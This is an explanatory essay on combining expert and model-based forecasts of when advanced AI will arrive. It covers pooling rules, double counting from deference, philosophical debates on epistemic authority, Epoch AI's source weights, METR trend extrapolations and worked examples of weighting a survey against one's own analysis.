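The 76% comes from a method in *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016), which applies it to two meteorologists who study the same weather data. Suppose the shared evidence supports either 80% or 40% for H, and each expert is 75% confident that it supports 80%. Each then says 70% (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4). If they make mistakes independently, their agreement raises the probability that the evidence supports 80% from 75% to 90%, which gives 76% for H (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4). More experts could raise the probability of H towards 80% but not past it, just as Dietrich and List's jurors cannot do better than their shared evidence allows.

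When the experts have some evidence in common and some of their own, the reader can multiply their odds and then divide by the odds that the shared evidence supports, so that it counts only once. Shared evidence for 60% has odds of 3 to 2:

7/3 × 7/3 ÷ 3/2 = 98/27, or 78%

If the shared evidence alone supports 80%, its odds are 4 to 1, and the same calculation gives odds of 49 to 36, or 58%. This is lower than the 70% both experts gave because each of them started from 80% and came down after learning something the other doesn't know. She therefore has two reasons to come down from 80%. This could happen with AI if public benchmark charts pointed to an early date and staff at two companies had each watched a different training run fail.

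Robert Clemen found in *Combining Overlapping Information* (1987) that dependence between experts can affect a decision maker's conclusion in surprising ways. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* reports that the combined forecast is "quite sensitive to the degree of dependence".

### What averaging assumes

The simplest rule is to average the experts' probabilities. AI Impacts does this for each year, then finds the year when the average reaches 50%. An average cannot fall outside the range of the forecasts, so it gives 70% for all five rows of the table.

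Averaging is exactly right if the experts interpret the same evidence differently, one interpretation is correct, and the reader thinks each is equally likely to be the correct one. If one expert says 50% and the other says 99%, she should say 74.5%. Averaging also makes sense if every forecast equals one true probability plus some random error. Satopää and colleagues find this assumption implausible, because it means that the forecasters are all trying to apply the same procedure to the same data and making many small mistakes. It is less implausible for surveys of AI researchers, who have read many of the same papers and whose answers shift with the wording of the question, but it still doesn't account for private evidence.

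Another rule takes the geometric mean of the odds, which means multiplying the experts' odds together and taking the nth root:

pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

Like averaging, taking the geometric mean of the experts' odds gives 70% when two experts both say 70%. The methods differ when one expert is nearly certain. For forecasts of 50% and 99%, the geometric mean of the odds gives 91%. If the second forecast rises to 99.9%, it gives 97%, while the average stays at about 75%. This sensitivity helps if the second expert has seen something decisive, but hurts if he wrote 99.9% carelessly.

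The geometric mean of odds can also produce probabilities that don't sum to 100%. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* shows this with three events of which exactly one must happen. For a timeline, the events could be that H's machines arrive before 2035, between 2035 and 2050, or later than that (or never). Suppose three experts each give 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean of the odds gives each event about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%, whereas averaging the probabilities gives each event one third. An analyst can rescale the results to 100%, but the forecast for one period may then depend on how she divided up the other periods.

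### Multiplying the odds

Easwaran and colleagues propose multiplying the odds without taking a root. For two people with probabilities p and q, the combined probability is

pq / [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

This rule gave the 84% figure. In its basic form, it suits people who started at even odds, have completely independent evidence and are equally reliable. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) explains that, for opinions about objective chances, the rule in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own.

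The rule can produce a probability higher than anyone's forecast, and this is sometimes correct. In an example that Easwaran and colleagues take from the philosopher David Christensen, a doctor is 97% confident that she has worked out the right dose of a drug. An equally qualified colleague, who worked it out independently, is 96% confident of the same dose. The doctor should become more confident when she learns that her colleague got the same answer, but averaging would lower her confidence to 96.5%.

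Easwaran and colleagues offer the rule as a shortcut for people who cannot do the full Bayesian calculation, and acknowledge that it counts shared evidence once for every person who has it. Suppose METR publishes a result that ten experts all consider twice as likely if H is true as if it is false. Each expert's odds double, and so does the geometric mean of their odds, but the product rises by a factor of 1,024.

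### Pushing an average towards 0 or 1

Many forecasting researchers use a compromise called extremizing. They average the forecasts and then move the result closer to 0 or 1 by raising its odds to a power a greater than 1. With a = 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why moving an average forecast further from 50% can help. First, random errors near the ends of the scale pull the average towards the middle, because a forecaster who should say 99% can err upwards by only one point but downwards by many. Second, forecasters give less extreme probabilities when they know they lack information. Someone who says 60% may mean that the event looks likely but that other people know things she doesn't. If everyone says 60% for different reasons, someone who knew all the reasons could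 be much more confident.

Baron and colleagues tested this on forecasts of international events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. For each question, they split the forecasters into halves by self-rated expertise. The value of a that would have made the average forecast most accurate was 2.43 for the more expert half and 3.08 for the less expert half. They suggest that the more expert forecasters held back less because they had more of the available information. In their model, forecasters who knew they had all of it would not hold back at all, and the group's median forecast would need no adjustment.

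This suggests that AI forecasts need less extremizing than election forecasts, at least to the extent that researchers work from shared evidence. Borrowing a value of a from another subject would be a mistake. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, tested a similar method on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts, and it beat several widely used rules. But according to the blog post *Aggregating forecasts*, they could only narrow the best value of a to between about 1.2 and 3.9. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* lists this freedom to choose a as a reason for scepticism about the method.

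Analysts can also push the average in the wrong direction. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* argues that they should push it away from the base rate, meaning the usual frequency of such events, rather than away from 50%. For the two experts who came down from 80% to 70%, the 80% serves as the base rate. Pushing their average away from 50% would raise it above 70%, while pushing it away from 80% would lower it towards the right answer, 58%. Sometimes the average should instead move closer to the base rate. On several public data sets, the paper's method moved it closer in between 18% and 73% of cases.

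For people who started at even odds, a single formula covers the geometric mean, extremizing and multiplication:

combined odds = (geometric mean of the odds)ᵃ

Setting a to 1 gives the geometric mean, which is right when all the experts have the same evidence and interpret it the same way. Setting a to the number of experts gives the multiplicative rule, which is right when they share no evidence. Easwaran and colleagues suggest an intermediate value when experts are partly dependent. If five people are worth three independent ones, each person's odds get an exponent of 3/5, which is the same as setting a to 3. So a serves the same purpose as the equivalent number of independent experts in Clemen and Winkler's formula, and it is just as hard to determine for AI timelines. If a large group's pooled forecast is 70%, setting a to 2.5 raises it to 89%, and setting a to 10 raises it to near certainty.

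Averages of dates raise the same problem. Satopää and Ungar (2015) argue that a weighted average of forecasts, including forecasts of quantities, does not behave like a forecast based on all the forecasters' information. Suppose two experts would both have said 2060 before studying AI. Each then finds evidence that points to 2040 and gives it as much weight as the starting guess, so both say 2050. If they found the same evidence, 2050 is the right combined date. If they found separate evidence, the starting guess and the two pieces of evidence should count equally, which gives a combined date of about 2047, earlier than either expert's date.

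### How one person's reasons come to count three times

Some forecasts rest on other people's forecasts instead of evidence. Suppose Ana has studied the question and gives H a probability of 70%. Ben and Chloe have no evidence of their own, but they trust Ana and say 70% too. A reader who takes the three for independent experts multiplies their odds:

7/3 × 7/3 × 7/3 = 343/27, or 93%

She has counted Ana's reasons three times and should have stopped at 70%. Ana can make the same mistake. If she hears Ben's and Chloe's forecasts without knowing that they came from her own argument, she may take them as support and become more confident.

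The reader could have avoided this if Ben had told her his independent impression of 50%, which is what he would believe from his own reading of the evidence. His 70% was an all-things-considered belief, which also takes account of what other people think. Both answers are honest, but she could have learned only from the 50% that he had nothing to add. If Ben and Chloe had both said 50%, multiplying the odds would have given the right answer.

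Averaging can still give Ana's evidence too much weight, even though the average of three forecasts of 70% is 70%. Suppose Dan, who has independent evidence against H that is as strong as Ana's evidence for it, says 30%. Their evidence cancels out, so the reader should be at 50%. But the average of the four forecasts is 60%, because it counts Ana's evidence three times.

People with independent evidence can cause double counting just by talking to each other. Easwaran and colleagues describe three such people, one who is 80% confident in a claim and two who are 60% confident. Multiplying their odds gives 90%. If the two at 60% meet first and combine their opinions, both move to 69%. When the third person then multiplies her odds by both of theirs, she reaches 95%, because she counts their evidence twice. She can correct this by giving each of their opinions half weight, but only if she knows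 that they have talked.

Repeating someone else's view can add evidence. Muñoz (2018), in *Defeaters and Disqualifiers*, imagines Alice reporting what Bob wrote in a letter. Someone who has read the letter and is sure what it says no longer needs her report. But readers of a news agency's report may still learn something from a newspaper that prints the same story, since its editors probably checked it and might have rejected it if it were false. Similarly, Ben's forecast would be worth something if he had examined Ana's reasoning and would have refused to repeat her forecast if the reasoning were bad. If he would endorse her forecast 90% of the time when H is true and 60% when H is false, his agreement would raise the reader's probability for H from 70% to 78%.

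### Whom people say they defer to

In the October 2022 forum post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Sam Clarke argued that this kind of double counting was probably common. He suspected that few people who quoted a date had formed an independent impression, and that everyone was treating everyone else's date as independent when all of them came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". This would make people too confident in their dates, and hearing the same views repeatedly might make them think the question was largely settled. Groups of friends might also converge on a date for no good reason. Clarke asked people to say whom they were deferring to and how. For example, they could say that they had put their own numbers into someone else's model after half an hour's thought.

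Clarke also asked people whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines, and reported the results with a colleague in *Deference on AI timelines*. The 91 respondents were users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites with many discussions of AI risk. They most often named themselves, meaning their own independent impressions, and Ajeya Cotra, the researcher behind the 2020 model based on computing power. Each of these two answers was at least twice as common as any of the rest. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next. Giving more points to first choices than to third choices barely changed the results.

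Even these people are not separate sources. The survey report groups Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. Anyone who had simply adopted the date Cotra gave in 2020 would also have been off by about twenty years.

The survey supports Clarke's suspicion that a few people had a large influence on these forums, but it cannot show the same of AI researchers. Anyone could take part, and Clarke doubted that the respondents were representative even of forum users. A researcher who has never visited either site may take a date from a supervisor, a company's chief executive or a newspaper. Respondents also reported whom they deferred to but not how much. One commenter suggested that the results showed whom people claim to defer to, since admitting to having no view of one's own is embarrassing. Another suspected that some of the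 people named less often were deferring to those named more often, in which case the survey understated how concentrated the influence was.

People may not know when they are deferring. A commenter under Clarke's original post described a listener who hears that AI is a certain number of years away for certain technical reasons. She thinks the reasons persuaded her, but she accepted the date because she trusts the speaker, and the reasons were only an excuse. She has also heard only the arguments the speaker chose, which may leave out those on the other side.

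The same discussion suggests testing whether someone has a model of her own by asking what evidence would change her forecast. The reader with the benchmark charts passes this test in part, because she would move her date if METR's trend slowed down. She may find it harder to say what would change her assumption that success at software tasks will carry over to other knowledge work. If she absorbed that assumption from the people who popularised the charts, her date of 2034 is partly theirs, and she should not be impressed that they agree with her.

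Some forecasters publish a number close to their independent impression so that others don't count the same views repeatedly. One of them gives an even chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development within five years, and says that allowing for other people's opinions would make the range a bit wider and the middle date later. The same forecaster admits that an independent impression is hard to separate from other people's opinions, because these views were formed in conversation with many people. Publishing such a number helps only if readers know that it is close to an independent impression. Readers who take it for an all-things-considered belief will think the forecaster has already allowed for disagreement.

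There appears to be no direct evidence from 2025 or 2026 of how far surveyed AI researchers or LEAP's panellists rely on prominent forecasts or on one another. The forecasts for METR's measure were nearly identical, but a shared starting figure could have produced that agreement without any borrowing. AI Impacts could test for borrowing by showing a well-known forecast to a random half of its respondents before asking for a date. A large difference between the two halves' answers would show that many researchers are easily influenced. A small difference would be harder to interpret, because some respondents might have adopted that forecast before the survey.

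### Better for the forecaster, worse for the group

Deferring to others can still be reasonable. Easwaran and colleagues describe two people who share everything they know and agree on a probability. One of them then gathers more evidence and changes her probability. The other should simply adopt her new probability, because she knows everything he knows and more. Someone with little time to study AI is often in the second person's position, and would be less accurate if they insisted on a date of their own.

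But an expert who defers to another adds nothing to a survey, and can make its average worse. Suppose that 100 people answer, including one prominent forecaster whose date is typically off by 10 years. Another 40 have studied the question and are just as accurate. The remaining 59 know less, and their independent impressions are typically off by 20 years. If all these errors are unrelated, the accuracy of the average depends on whether the 59 report their own impressions or repeat the forecaster's date.

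| What the 59 report | Typical error of each one's date | Typical error of the average of all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The prominent forecaster's date | 10 years | 6.0 years |
| Their own independent impressions | 20 years | 1.7 years |

Deferring halves the error of each of the 59 but more than triples the error of the average. The difference is smaller if everyone also shares a mistake. If a shared error of typically eight years were added to the others, the average would be off by about 10.0 years with deference and 8.2 years without it.

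The 59 can keep both numbers instead of choosing, planning their own lives around the forecaster's date and giving the survey their independent impressions. But this is harder than it sounds. A commenter under Clarke's post points out that someone who replaces her own estimate with a smarter person's may become slightly more accurate but lose her own model of the question. She then has no independent impression to report, and when new evidence arrives she has to wait for the other person to interpret it.

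## Weighing expert opinion against direct analysis

The reader with the benchmark charts has one date from her own analysis and another from the expert surveys. She could adopt the experts' date, keep her own, or settle on one in between, and each option has serious defenders.

### Letting an authority's belief replace one's own reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that people should obey an authority if doing so helps them act on the reasons they already have better than they could by weighing those reasons themselves. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, applies this idea to belief. On Zagzebski's view, if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what an expert believes than by working it out myself, the expert's belief replaces my own reasons rather than being added to them.

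Raz bases his argument for this kind of replacement on track records, using the example of selling shares. In an invented version, an expert answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and I answer 60%. I will be right 80% of the time if I always follow him, but only 60% if I follow my own view whenever we disagree. Overruling him occasionally helps only if he is wrong in more than half of the cases I pick, and I have to pick them using my own less accurate judgment.

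Arnon Keren objects that, unlike an investor, who either sells or doesn't, someone who disagrees with an expert can suspend judgment and at least avoid a false belief. Zagzebski replies that the expert can suspend judgment too, so I still do best by believing what he believes and suspending judgment when he does. Her reply suits AI timelines, because experts can express doubt in their forecasts. If an expert spreads his probability from 2030 to 2100, following him means adopting that whole spread rather than only the year in the middle.

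Other philosophers treat an expert's word as evidence to add to our own reasons. Trent Dougherty doubts that people can set their own reasons aside even if they try, and Zagzebski agrees that the psychology needs study. Jennifer Lackey raises a more serious problem in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018). If an authority's belief has replaced all my reasons, I have no way to recognise an outrageous claim. Lackey suggests treating experts as advisers, whose opinions we consider along with everything else we know.

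Zagzebski can answer that people judge authority topic by topic. She allows that a Catholic may conclude that the Church is no more likely to be right about a particular teaching than she is herself. But the Catholic needs her own reasons to conclude this, so the answer concedes much of Lackey's point. The 2022 AI Impacts survey shows why those reasons matter. Its typical respondent gave a future date for a poker milestone that machines had already reached, so a reader who knew this but deferred to the survey would have given up a true belief.

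### Whether there are experts to defer to

Gregory Lewis defends a similar kind of deference in *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* (2017), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. His rule is to find the people best placed to answer a question, believe them if they agree, and have little confidence in any answer if they disagree. He thinks people should not give their own reading of the arguments extra weight just because it is theirs, since people persuaded by a bad argument feel just as convinced as people persuaded by a good one. Lewis still wants people to form and discuss independent impressions, as long as they act on their all-things-considered beliefs. Experts disagree widely about AI timelines, so following his rule means adopting a broad range of dates rather than the survey's headline year.

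Yudkowsky took nearly the opposite view in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He argues that a technology can look decades away even to the people about to build it, partly because they judge the distance by how hard it is to get results with their present tools. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one.

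The argument is that the likelihood ratio for what experts say is close to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers would say "decades away" with probability 0.90 if AI were five years away and 0.95 if it were fifty. The ratio is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, so hearing them say it should hardly change anyone's mind.

However, two anecdotes cannot show that the real numbers are so close. Yudkowsky chose cases in which experts were too pessimistic, and someone else could list technologies, such as fusion power, that experts expected much too soon. AI researchers also seem to respond to evidence, since their expected wait for HLMI has shortened over successive surveys. Yudkowsky's examples are better evidence that a government should not conclude from "decades away" that it can safely wait.

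In *AI Timelines: Where the Arguments, and the "Experts," Stand* (2021), Holden Karnofsky questions whether the relevant experts exist. AI researchers know how to build the systems, economists study growth, and superforecasters are good at predicting events a year or so ahead. No established field trains people to forecast AI over decades or tests whether they can. Someone who argues for an early date therefore neither contradicts an expert consensus nor relies on one. Karnofsky thinks people should take the arguments seriously now instead of waiting for such a field to develop.

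The lack of a field devoted to AI timelines is a good reason to give surveys less weight than we would give geologists on the age of a rock, but it doesn't justify readers trusting themselves more, since they lack that expertise too. Expertise also comes in degrees. Participants in the 2022 tournament forecast far better than educated members of the public, although none of them was an expert on AI timelines in Karnofsky's sense.

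### Deferring to one person

Where there is no recognised profession, people often follow an individual instead. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argues against giving Yudkowsky's estimates more weight than those of other intelligent people who have studied AI risk for a long time. Yudkowsky may have thought about the subject longer than anyone, and by 2022 he was treating catastrophe as virtually certain.

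The post is mainly about risk, but some of its examples concern timelines. In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010, and he expected it to wipe out humanity by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he expected a few programmers with a key insight and little computing power to set off an abrupt leap in AI. Hanson emphasized computing power and data more, and both have since proved central.

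Garfinkel calls these examples cherry-picked and says a fuller list would look better. Some readers also objected that original thinkers collect failed predictions because they say something new, while people who repeat the consensus have no record to criticise. The objection is fair, but it is a better reason to read Yudkowsky's arguments than to adopt his probabilities, since someone can be excellent at finding ideas worth studying and poor at judging how likely they are.

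Yudkowsky's failed forecasts also count against relying too much on direct analysis. He based them on his own detailed reasoning about how the technology would develop, which is the method he recommends over deference.

Relying on one favourite expert makes sense only if that expert is much more accurate than the others. If 20 experts are each typically off by 12 years, and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, their average will typically be off by about 7.9 years. The favourite's typical error would have to be about a third smaller than the others' to match that average.

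### Whether the numbers are good enough for policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that policymakers should give no weight to estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. An insurer can base the probability of a car crash on past crashes, and an astronomer can base the probability of an asteroid strike on physics. There are no past cases of human extinction caused by AI, and no accepted theory for predicting it, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor call the results speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification", because they think expressing a judgment as a percentage makes it look better founded than it is.

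The objection applies only partly to timelines, and it applies more the further a forecast goes beyond what anyone has measured. Someone forecasting the length of software tasks that AI will complete next year can draw on several years of measurements and will soon find out whether the forecast was right. Someone forecasting HLMI in 2042 must also judge how success at software carries over to surgery and plumbing. No earlier technology took over every kind of work, so there is no precedent for that judgment.

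Dates are also easier to test than small probabilities of disaster. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 0.1% both expect humanity to survive, so its survival would be only very weak evidence for one estimate over the other. But forecasts of 2032 and 2047 imply different things about the next ten years.

Defenders of forecasting reply that governments cannot avoid these judgments. A ministry that does not prepare is acting as though advanced AI were unlikely to arrive soon, and stating a probability would at least let others hold it to account. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that governments have to set priorities and do not worry much about an alien invasion. But people can measure progress towards advanced AI, which justifies some preparation even if nobody can show that 2042 is a better forecast than 2047.

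### The opinions inside a model

Direct analysis also relies on opinion, because a model contains the opinions of whoever built it. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, known as biological anchors, for example, estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI from biological comparisons, such as the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime or the computation evolution needed to produce the brain. It then uses trends in algorithmic efficiency, hardware prices and willingness to spend to estimate when someone could afford that much computation.

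A 2023 review of timelines by Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, reports that the estimates of the computation required range from about 10²⁴ to 10⁵² operations. If the computation people could afford grew fourfold every year, it would take about 47 years to go from the lowest estimate to the highest. Cotra had to judge how likely each anchor was to be the right one, and no measurement determines that. Sarma and colleagues note that modest changes in the biological estimates can change the model's predicted date by decades.

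A forecast also depends on what counts as transformative AI. Cotra's median estimate for its arrival moved from 2052 to 2040 in two years, although she was still using the same model. She had lowered her estimate of what an AI must do to count as transformative, and had become more confident that scaling up deep learning would be enough. Anyone who had accepted 2052 as the model's output was relying on her earlier opinions on both points.

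Even a model that ignores the details of AI depends on such choices. Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors" treat AI research as a long series of failed attempts and ask how likely the next ones are to succeed. Davidson generalises a rule from the mathematician Laplace. After n failures, Laplace's rule gives this chance of at least one success in the next m attempts:

m / (n + m + 1)

If each year since 1956 counts as an attempt, there were 64 failures by the end of 2019, and Laplace's rule gives a chance of success by the end of 2035 of 16/81, or about 20%. If serious attempts began only in 2000, there were 20 failures and the chance is 16/37, or about 43%. Davidson considers the rule too optimistic, because it gives the first attempt a 50% chance, and replaces it with versions that start lower. But someone still has to choose when the attempts began and how likely the first one was to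 succeed.

METR's trend needs fewer assumptions because it starts from measured performance. Sarma and colleagues report that the length of software tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, with signs of a faster pace more recently. To get a date from this trend, the reader has to choose a doubling time and a target task length. The table extrapolates from 16 hours in April 2026, using the seven-month doubling time and an illustrative one of four months.

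| Goal, in human working time | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
| One month (160 hours) | 2028 | 2027 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 2030 | 2028 |
| A forty-year career (80,000 hours) | 2033 | 2030 |

Changing the goal moves the date by up to five years, and changing the rate moves it by up to three. All six dates are for software tasks that AI completes only half the time. A reader who wants greater reliability, or cares about other kinds of work, has to make a further judgment.

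By 2026 the trend had also passed the range that its tests could measure reliably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached at least that level. Readers can still extend the trend line, but for now they cannot check whether the latest models fall on it. This matters more than ordinary measurement error. METR's March 2026 correction, for example, lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, which would delay the dates in the table by only a month or two.

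Relying on direct analysis can also mean deferring to someone's opinion. Zagzebski allows that even a satellite navigation system can be an authority. A forecasting model can be one too, so someone who adopts its date without understanding its assumptions is deferring to the people who chose them. Unlike a bare date from a survey respondent, a published model lets others find and change its assumptions.

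### What trends and surveys say in 2026

Forecasts based on trends mostly give earlier dates than surveys do. Sarma and colleagues expect AI to complete week-long projects by the late 2020s if METR's longer-run trend continues, or by late 2026 or early 2027 if the recent acceleration lasts. They also report that models based on computing power now give central dates around 2030 when updated with newer data. The latest surveys gave 2042 for HLMI and 2050 for LEAP's version of AGI. In early 2026, the Metaculus forecast fell in between, at about 2033, but its criteria for AGI are easier to meet than most.

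The difference comes partly from the different goals and partly from the age of the HLMI answers. Extending a trend line also means assuming that whatever has driven progress will continue to drive it. Survey respondents can expect a shortage of data, money or ideas, though nobody knows how many considered one.

The two kinds of forecast contradict each other less than their central dates suggest. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the best-known proponents of early dates, gave a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But his 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050, so it included both surveys' dates.

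### How Epoch AI weighted models and forecasters

Few organisations have written down how much they trust each source on AI timelines. Epoch AI did so in its 2023 review, and its method is still instructive, although the dates are outdated. Eight staff members weighted five models by how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate. They separately weighted five judgment-based forecasts by how likely each forecaster or group was to be well calibrated on this question.

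| Source | Median date | Average weight |
|---|---|---|
| **Models** | | |
| Biological anchors | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | After 2100 | 0.28 |
| Past shifts to faster economic growth | After 2100 | 0.16 |
| Simulation of a whole human brain | 2064 | 0.03 |
| Rate of past insights in AI | After 3000 | 0.03 |
| All models combined | 2089 | |
| **Judgment** | | |
| Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters | 2043 | 0.40 |
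| Metaculus | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Ajeya Cotra | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Holden Karnofsky | 2060 | 0.12 |
| AI Impacts survey of 2022 | 2059 | 0.08 |
| All judgments combined | 2045 | |

The staff gave eight Samotsvety forecasters five times the weight of a survey of 738 AI researchers. They knew and trusted Samotsvety's forecasting record, and they disagreed more about how much the researchers' opinions were worth, giving the survey individual weights from 0.01 to 0.18. Their choice is open to question because superforecasters have done worse than experts on AI. The eight staff members worked on timeline models every day, but they could not settle by analysis which model to believe, and their weights for biological anchors ranged from 0.14 to 0.83.

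The 44-year gap between the combined dates could suggest that people ignore the models' results. Differences in how Epoch AI combined the two groups explain little of the gap. It averaged probabilities for the models and took the geometric mean of odds for the judgments, and it warned that the combined dates were sensitive to the rule. But with the published weights and probabilities, the judgments give about a 57% chance of transformative AI or AGI by 2050 under either rule, while the models give 29% under one and 24% under the other.

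The models' combined date is late mostly because of the models that use little information about how AI works. Semi-informative priors, past shifts in economic growth and the rate of past insights together had 47% of the weight, and each gave a chance of 21% or less by 2100. Biological anchors alone gave 2052, only seven years after the date from the combined judgments. The gap is therefore mainly between people who extrapolated recent progress in AI and models that relied on broader historical patterns. Samotsvety's forecasts had recently moved much earlier, largely because its members had switched from using historical patterns to extrapolating recent progress.

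We can't tell from the gap which group was right, or whether the forecasters knew something the models left out. They may have rejected the models' methods, or accepted them and put in different numbers. We also can't use the weights to decide how much to trust models compared with people, because the staff never compared the two groups. Averaging 2089 and 2045 would be a mistake because it would count some of the same reasoning twice. The forecasters had access to the models, and Cotra derived her personal date from her own model.

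### Calculating a weight

An invented example shows how to weigh a survey against one's own analysis. A reader's model gives 2032 for some milestone, with a standard error of 6 years, meaning that such estimates are typically off by about that much. A survey gives 2047 for the same milestone, with a standard error of 12 years. If s₁ is the model's standard error, s₂ the survey's and ρ the correlation between their errors, the survey's weight in the most accurate weighted average is

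w = (s₁² − ρs₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂)

and the combined date is

(1 − w) × 2032 + w × 2047

If the errors are independent, w is 36/180, or 20%, and the combined date is 2035. If the correlation is 0.5, the numerator of w is 36 − 0.5 × 6 × 12, which is zero, so the combined date is 2032.

| Correlation of errors | Survey's weight | Combined date | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2035 | 5.4 years |
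| 0.25 | 12.5% | 2034 | 5.8 years |
| 0.5 | 0% | 2032 | 6.0 years |
| 0.7 | −18% | 2029 | 5.8 years |

The survey's weight reaches zero when ρ equals s₁/s₂. This happens, for example, when the survey's error is the model's error plus unrelated error. Someone who already has the model's estimate then learns nothing from the survey, which is Yudkowsky's argument about screening off in numerical form.

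By the same formula, Zagzebski is exactly right that the expert's belief should replace my own reasons when my estimated date is the expert's date plus my own unrelated mistakes. My date should then get no weight. If I know something the expert doesn't, or make fewer of certain mistakes, my date should usually get some weight, as Lackey's view implies.

At a correlation of 0.7, the survey's weight is negative, which puts the combined date earlier than both estimates. The survey's date is 15 years later than the model's, and when the errors are that closely linked, this gap suggests that both dates are too late, the survey's by more. But this conclusion depends on knowing the correlation quite precisely, and nobody knows it for AI timelines, so a cautious reader would not set the survey's weight below zero.

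The calculation simplifies in several other ways.

- It assumes that neither source is usually early or usually late, or that the reader has already corrected for this.
- It treats each forecast as one year with an error around it, whereas real forecasts have long tails and include some chance of "never".
- It requires both sources to forecast the same milestone, which published forecasts seldom do.
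- It takes the standard errors as known. The survey's 12 years is a judgment about how far off such surveys are, and neither the spread of the answers nor the number of respondents can supply it.

The reader's estimate of her own accuracy matters most. If her model is off by 12 years instead of 6, the two sources deserve equal weight unless their errors are perfectly correlated, and the combined date moves to between 2039 and 2040. People who build a model can easily overlook errors in its assumptions, so 6 years is more likely to be too low than too high. If the standard errors are 6 and 12 years and the errors are independent, the two dates would typically differ by about 13 years. A gap of 15 years is therefore unremarkable, but a gap of 40 would suggest that at least one of the standard errors is much too small.

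### A layperson, a policymaker and a specialist

A layperson who knows AI mainly from the news should give her own date very little weight. Suppose her guess is typically off by 24 years and the survey by 12, and the errors have a correlation of 0.5 because she and the respondents have heard many of the same claims. Her guess should then get no weight, and even if the errors were independent, it should get only 20%. Choosing whom to follow is harder. If she can't tell which expert is best, she does better with a range that covers the main surveys and published trend forecasts than with the date given by the expert who impresses her most. She should also check what each forecast is about, which takes no technical knowledge.

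A policymaker may not need an exact weight. If the errors in the example follow a normal distribution, the milestone has a 69% chance of arriving by 2035 according to the model and a 16% chance according to the survey. Suppose a government could build a testing centre for $1 billion, and that lacking one would cost $8 billion if the milestone arrived by then. The centre is worth building if the chance is above 12.5%, which is true of both estimates and any average of them. If the centre cost $4 billion, the chance would have to be above 50%, and the decision would depend on whether the model deserved more than about 64% of the weight. Officials should spend time on weighting only when the weights could change the decision.

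Sarma and colleagues similarly advise governments to prepare for several scenarios instead of planning around one date. They suggest agreeing in advance on events that would trigger a review, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. Officials can then act on direct evidence as it arrives. But if the earliest forecasts are right, governments may have too little time to respond after the trigger, so some preparations have to begin while the sources still disagree.

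A specialist who has tested her own model against past results may reasonably give a general survey little or no weight, especially if its respondents used the same public data and their answers are now out of date. She should give more weight to someone with different evidence, and even more to a critic who has found a mistake in her model. She can correct the mistake instead of averaging the critic's date with hers. She can still learn from the survey that most of her colleagues expect a later date, which is a reason to look for the assumption they disagree on.
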